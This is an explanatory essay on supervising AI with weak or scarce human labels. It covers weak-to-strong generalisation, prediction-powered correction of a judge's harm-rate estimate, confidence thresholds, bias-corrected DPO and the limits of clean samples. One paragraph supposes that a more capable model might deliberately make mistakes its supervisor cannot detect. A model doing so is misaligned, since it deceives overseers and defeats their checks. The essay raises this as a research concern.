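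*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why coherent labels are often right. If a pretrained model assigns a set of labels high probability, those labels have a short description in terms of what the model has already learned. Looking for the shortest description discourages the model from fitting accidents in the data, as a penalty on complicated solutions does in ordinary training. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide to what counts as simple, because it has learned from the largest sample of data. But if that sample contains a popular misconception, the misconception may be coherent too. The paper also describes the whole pipeline as semi-supervised. Even without labels, the pipeline depends on people, who wrote the pretraining text, chose the examples and described the task.

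### Do small models resemble people?

The larger hope is that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. Burns and colleagues themselves raise two main doubts about this comparison.

Human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. GPT-4 had little practice at predicting GPT-2's errors, but a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a hurried rater will say. Training on that rater's labels could then teach it to predict the rater instead of judging the request. Larger students have been found to copy fewer mistakes, but this offers only limited reassurance because those mistakes came from small models.

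Their other doubt is that pretraining may have made the tests too easy, because the text probably contained many questions like those in the language tasks, along with people's answers. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to bring out. To address this in part, they used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels. Jeon and colleagues repeated this test and got 54.9% for the supervisor, 66.8% for the student and 74.5% for the ceiling. So a student can outdo its supervisor without having seen people's answers, although these were still pictures of things that people recognise easily.

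Errors that the supervisor and student share are another problem. Researchers running an experiment have the correct labels and can see when both models are wrong, but people supervising a system that knows more than they do would not have those labels. If a person and the system both wrongly believe that two cleaning products are safe to mix, the person's label will be wrong and the system will have no reason to reject it. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues, which argues that capable models tend to think alike and that this undermines the use of AI for oversight.

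The experiments also assume that the student isn't trying to mislead anyone. A more capable system might recognise which mistakes its supervisor can't detect and make them on purpose. None of these students had an incentive to do that, so their results can't show whether weak labels would correct this behaviour. Searching for coherence might not help either, because the rule "what the rater would believe" also produces consistent labels. The blog test gives some evidence that ICM doesn't settle on that rule, since its labels were far more accurate than people's, but nobody benefited from a wrong answer in that test.

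These doubts don't rule out using the method on today's models, where people can still check a sample of the results. To make the experiments more realistic, Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds label data for a strong model, which would replace a small model's mistakes with human ones. They also suggest using reinforcement learning to optimise against a reward model trained on weak labels, since their tests measured only how often such a reward model picked the right reply from a fixed pair.

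## How to spend a small budget of human labels

Suppose a developer has 100,000 weak labels, a fifth of them wrong at random, and can pay for 2,000 gold labels. By the exchange rate between noisy and clean labels, the weak labels are worth about 36,000 clean ones, so training on the gold labels too brings the total to about 38,000. The developer could instead use the gold labels to find a labeller that is wrong only a tenth of the time, and have it relabel all the texts. The 100,000 new labels would be worth 64,000 clean ones, and a few hundred gold labels would be enough to tell which labeller is more accurate.

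That comparison assumes that the errors are random and that a better labeller exists. Developers can also use gold labels to correct a judge model's estimate of the harm rate and to find kinds of failure that nobody has noticed. These uses compete for the budget because the most useful items to label for one purpose are often poor choices for another. Developers also can't fairly test a model on labels they used to train it.

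### Training on a few hard cases

Gold labels are most useful for training when they contain information the weak labels lack. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people label 1,275 difficult prompts as safe or harmful and write a sentence about what each user was trying to achieve. They then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to state the user's intent before giving its verdict. A wrong verdict earned no reward, and the reward for a correct one depended partly on a judge model's rating of how well the stated intent matched the human-written sentence.

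This classifier had the highest average F1 score on five outside benchmarks, ahead of several dedicated guard classifiers and GPT-5.4. It also beat a version that had to state an intent but was rewarded only for the format and the right verdict, so the written sentences seem to have helped. However, on a sample of 100, the judge that compared intents agreed with an expert only 74% of the time, while a second person agreed with the expert 80% of the time.

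### Choosing an automatic labeller

*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model from Switzerland, reports using 800 gold labels to choose a classifier for prompts whose answers depend on a person's ideology. Volunteers at two Swiss universities supplied the labels, and the developers tried four models with four sets of instructions each. They wanted to train Apertus separately on these prompts, using a judge model that scores replies against a charter of Swiss values.

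| Accuracy against the volunteers' labels | Instructions 1 | Instructions 2 | Instructions 3 | Instructions 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.5% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 71.0% | 72.4% | 59.3% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.4% | 65.6% | 60.6% | 62.3% |

They chose Qwen3 32B, which then sorted more than 380,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B would have come last if they had tried only the first set of instructions.

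The test probably used fewer than 800 prompts. Every accuracy in the first three rows corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 214, which suggests that several volunteers labelled each of about 214 prompts. The margin of error on 73.4% would then be about 6 points. Eight of the 16 combinations scored between 70% and 74%, so Qwen3 may not be the best of them, and the highest of 16 scores usually slightly overstates the true accuracy. But choosing a labeller takes fewer gold labels than measuring its accuracy precisely, because picking the wrong one of two nearly equal classifiers does little harm.

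The volunteers agreed in only 66% of pairwise comparisons, so there was little room for a classifier to match them more closely. Their labels also indicate controversy rather than harm. Because serious harm is rare, a developer choosing between safety labellers would need a gold set with extra harmful examples instead of a random sample.

Gold labels can also be used to set a confidence threshold for a judge's verdicts. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. Its confidence is the larger of that probability and 1 minus it. Using 100 gold labels, they found that 0.93 was the lowest threshold above which Jev's verdicts were right at least 95% of the time. For a newer version of Jev, the same procedure would have given 0.86, but the change depended on only one or two of the 100 labels. They kept 0.93, which still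 met the 95% standard.

### Correcting a judge's average

Even a poor judge can help measure how common harm is, if people check some of its verdicts. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The estimate is

judge's average over all items + average of (human label − judge's label) over the gold items

where a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose a judge flags 4% of a million replies, and people label 1,000 of those replies, picked at random.

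| Invented figures | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 35 | 25 |
| People: harmless | 5 | 935 |

People flag 60 of the 1,000 and the judge flags 40, so the average difference is 2 percentage points. The estimate is 4% + 2% = 6.0%.

The 1,000 human labels alone also give 6.0%, but with a wider margin of error. The variance of a single label is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, which gives a 95% margin of 1.5 points. With the judge, the margin depends almost entirely on the variance of the differences between the human and judge labels, because the judge's average over a million replies adds almost no error. The differences are zero for 970 of the 1,000 replies, and their variance is 0.030 − 0.02² = 0.0296, which gives a margin of 1.1 points. Getting the same margin without the judge would take about 1,900 human labels.

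The estimate improves because we can measure how unusual the gold sample is. Suppose the judge happened to flag 50 of the 1,000 gold replies and people flagged 68. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 6.8%. But the judge flags 5% of the gold sample and only 4% of all replies, so the sample evidently contains too many suspicious ones. The corrected estimate adds the 1.8-point gap between people and the judge on the gold sample to the judge's overall rate, giving 4% + 1.8% = 5.8%.

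A narrower margin of error can change a decision. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's share of unsafe replies is above a chosen limit, using a small set with both human and judge labels and a large set with only judge labels. Suppose a company will release its model only if it can show with 95% confidence that fewer than 7% of replies are harmful. In the invented example, the upper confidence bound is 6.9% with the judge's labels and 7.2% without them, so the company could release the model only if it used the judge's labels.

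*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for any sample size and any judge error rates, but a bad judge can still make it less precise. If the judge and the people had only ten flags in common instead of 35, they would disagree on 80 replies, and the margin would grow to 1.7 points, wider than it would be without the judge. The usual solution is to multiply all the judge's labels by a weight. Here, a weight of about 0.2 would reduce the margin to just under 1.5 points.

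### Why each item needs a known chance of selection

The correction assumes that the judge errs as often in the gold sample as in the full million replies. If reviewers pick replies that look interesting, the judge's error rate in the sample may differ from its rate in the full set.

The chances of selection don't have to be equal, as long as the developer knows them. Suppose people label 500 of the 40,000 replies that the judge flagged and 500 of the 960,000 that it passed. If the rates in the table hold, they find about 438 harmful replies in the first group and 13 in the second. Counting every label equally would put the harm rate at 45%. But each label in the first group stands for 80 replies and each label in the second stands for 1,920, so the correct calculation is

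(438 × 80 + 13 × 1,920) / 1,000,000 = 6.0%

The margin of error is about 1.3 points, wider than it would be with a plain random sample combined with the judge's verdicts. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the replies that the judge passed, and this plan assigns only half of the labels to them. If people had labelled only flagged replies, the estimate would have left out the roughly 25,000 harmful replies that the judge missed, and no weighting could have corrected it.

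Developers often want to decide what to label as they go, for instance by reading more replies about a subject after finding a failure there. The choice of each item then depends on earlier labels, which the standard method doesn't allow for. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends that method to sites such as Arena, where people compare replies from two models and the site uses earlier votes to decide which models to show next. The site records the probability of picking each pair, and the extended method divides each vote's contribution by that probability. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance of being picked therefore counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance.

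The method also sets a separate weight on the judge's predictions for each pair of models. Sargent and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result is at least as precise as using the human votes alone. A better judge lets the site show fewer randomly chosen pairs and more pairs that cost little to run. In experiments on synthetic data, this cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

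However, they also prove that some random selection has to continue unless the judge is perfect. If the site stopped showing one pair of models, no one could detect a mistake in the judge's predictions about that pair. Their experiments rank models rather than estimate rates of harm. The same principle should apply to a harm rate, since it is also an average, but a safety team would have to record how likely it was to pick each reply, which people who choose replies on a hunch rarely do.

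### Correcting preferences during training

The same idea can correct a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), using many preference pairs labelled by a judge and a few labelled by both the judge and a person:

corrected loss = average loss on the judge-labelled pairs + average of w × (loss with the person's label − loss with the judge's label) on the gold pairs

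The two losses in the brackets cancel when the person and the judge agree, so the correction only matters when they disagree, when it subtracts the loss on the judge's label and adds the loss on the person's. With 80,000 judge-labelled pairs, 1,000 gold pairs and w = 1, each gold pair counts as much as 80 judge-labelled pairs, so 100 disagreements in the gold set represent about 8,000 undetected mistakes in the judge's labels.

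The weight w is needed when different models wrote the replies in the two sets. It makes gold pairs count more if their replies are typical of the judge-labelled set, by dividing each reply's probability under the model that wrote the judge-labelled replies by its probability under the model that wrote the gold replies. These ratios can become extreme for long texts. If every token in a 100-token reply is 5% more probable under the first model, the ratio is 1.05^100, or about 130. The proof assumes that the weights are bounded.

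In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset, then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. In another test, Qwen3 1.7B served as the judge and a larger Qwen3 model stood in for the person. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The reported results are the rates at which an automated evaluator preferred the trained model's text to a comparison text. Where there were two sampling settings to choose from, the results come from the more predictable one.

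| Test | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, 40% flipped | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, 40% flipped | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% flipped | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed 77% to 92% of the gap with randomly flipped labels, and 60% with the weak judge. The weak judge is the more realistic case because its errors are not random.

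The experiments omit an important comparison with training on the gold labels alone. By the exchange rate, 80 labels with 40% random errors are worth only about three clean ones, so in the first three tests nearly all the information was in the 20% of labels that had been restored. Ordinary DPO may have done badly mainly because it treated the flipped labels as equally reliable. Zhu and colleagues' work on weak labels gives reason to suspect that training on the gold labels alone would have done well. The tests therefore show that the correction is better than naive mixing, but not how much the judge's labels contributed.

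Xia and colleagues propose a second method, which doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. The model writes new replies during training, and the method directly estimates how often people would prefer them to the starting model's. In theory it needs weaker assumptions, but in four tests like those above it closed only 21% to 46% of the gap. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers leave the connection with safety to future work.

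Both methods assume that the human labels are accurate and independent. They are also likely to miss rare blind spots. If one pair in 1,000 concerns tracking a partner's phone, a random gold set of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains exactly one, the correction for that subject depends entirely on one person's answer.

### Searching where a classifier is unsure

When failures are rare, a developer who reads at random is likely to find too few of them. A common alternative is to label the items that are hardest for a classifier to classify. Ferrao and colleagues chose their 1,275 prompts this way. They trained an ensemble of classifiers on part of the public dataset WildGuardMix, ran it on the rest, and had people label the prompts for which its combined estimate of the probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65.

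A label is most informative when the answer is hard to predict. If the ensemble's probabilities are right, a person will contradict its more likely answer half the time on a prompt it rates at 50%, but only once in 100 on a prompt it rates at 1%. The selected prompts were difficult, and 70.1% of them are labeled adversarial in WildGuardMix, meaning they were written to get around safety measures. The annotators' labels differed from the original ones on 28% of the prompts, although the annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.55). That 28% is not the noise rate of WildGuardMix as a whole, because the prompts were chosen for being hard.

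If people label only the requests that the classifier scores between 0.35 and 0.65, they miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A classifier that has learned to treat phone tracking as harmless may give every such request a 1% chance of being harmful, so people never see these requests.

Lee and colleagues measured how often Jev makes such mistakes. Some developers accept a judge's confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. On a test set with human labels, a confidence threshold of 0.93 would have sent 19.4% of the replies to the second judge. But Jev had passed 30 of the 267 harmful replies (11.2%) with confidence above the threshold, so the second judge would never have seen them. Jev flagged no harmless replies with confidence above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful replies, but then 63% of all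 replies had to go to the second judge.

Checking the confident verdicts with another classifier helps only partly. Llama Guard 3 also confidently missed 15 of the 30 replies, compared with about three if the classifiers' errors were independent. In a later check of replies a model wrote during training, people found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

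Disagreement between judges still helps people choose which replies to read when looking for harm. In the same check, people considered 13.3% of replies harmful when Jev had confidently passed them but another guard, Qwen3Guard, had not called them safe. When both called a reply safe, the share was about 0.1%.

But undisputed replies usually far outnumber disputed ones, so a developer also needs to read a random sample of them and look for a pattern in the failures. If three of the 13 harmful replies in the earlier invented example were about tracking a partner, the developer would next search the whole collection for similar requests and label 100 of those. The new labels would be valuable for training, but treating them as a random sample would make the estimate of the overall harm rate far too high.

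### Checking the steps behind a label

When a person and a judge disagree about a preference pair, the disagreement alone doesn't show which other labels are likely to be wrong for the same reason. Those are easier to find among Lyu and Rahmani's labels, because a program can recompute each label from stored answers and fixed rules without calling the language model again.

One wrong answer can reverse a preference. Suppose a student writing a history essay asks why nineteenth-century poisoners were so hard to catch, and one reply explains while the other refuses. The subject is sensitive, but the setting is historical and the student doesn't ask how to do anything, so under the rules the explanation is "helpful compliance" and the refusal is an "unjustified refusal". If the model wrongly records that the student wants a specific method, the verdicts become "harmful compliance" and "justified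 refusal", and the refusal becomes the preferred reply.

Both replies share the same stored answers about the prompt, so the mistake affects every pair built from that prompt. Developers can also use the records to find other labels at risk. If they learn that the model often misreads requests in this way, they can use a program to change that one answer throughout the dataset, recompute the labels, and list the pairs whose winner changes. People then need to check only one question about each prompt in those pairs. Lyu and Rahmani did not test this use, but their records contain the necessary data.

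They also used a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to confirm that no two rules can give different verdicts on the same answers, and they listed every combination of answers that no rule covers. These checks don't test whether the answers are correct. The answers about replies, such as whether a reply is a refusal, came from an earlier run of the same model, and nobody checked them against human labels.

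### What a clean sample can't rule out

Finding no failures in a sample doesn't mean that there are none. If a share p of all replies are failures, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

highest plausible failure rate = 3 / n

If 1,000 checked replies contain no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million replies. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks without a failure, which would cost $135,000 at the lowest price per label reported for OpenAI's work in Kenya.

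The limit is much weaker for a single subject. If only five of the 1,000 replies concern phone tracking and all five are fine, the failure rate on that subject could still be as high as 45%. (The rule of three gives 60% here, because it is accurate only for larger samples.)

The rule also shows that prediction-powered inference can understate uncertainty. If people and the judge agree on all 1,000 gold replies, every difference is zero and the formula gives a margin of error close to zero. But the judge could still be wrong on up to 0.3% of all replies, which is a large error if it flags only 0.1% of them.

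All these calculations treat the human label as the truth. Suppose the people in the earlier example recognise only two in three harmful replies and never flag a harmless one. They flag 6% of replies, but the true rate is 9%. With 10,000 labels instead of 1,000, the margin of error would shrink from 1.1 points to about 0.3, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong number. Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's estimate towards the gold labels, including any mistakes in them. Expert review of some labels can reveal these mistakes, but only if the experts know something the original labellers didn't.

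Annotators sometimes disagree about what they are measuring. The two who checked replies for Lee and colleagues agreed little more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.21). Based on a final label for each reply, 13.3% of the disputed replies were harmful. That share would have been 33.3% if one annotator calling a reply harmful were enough, and zero if both had to. More labels would narrow the margin of error around each figure, but the developer would still have to decide which one to use.
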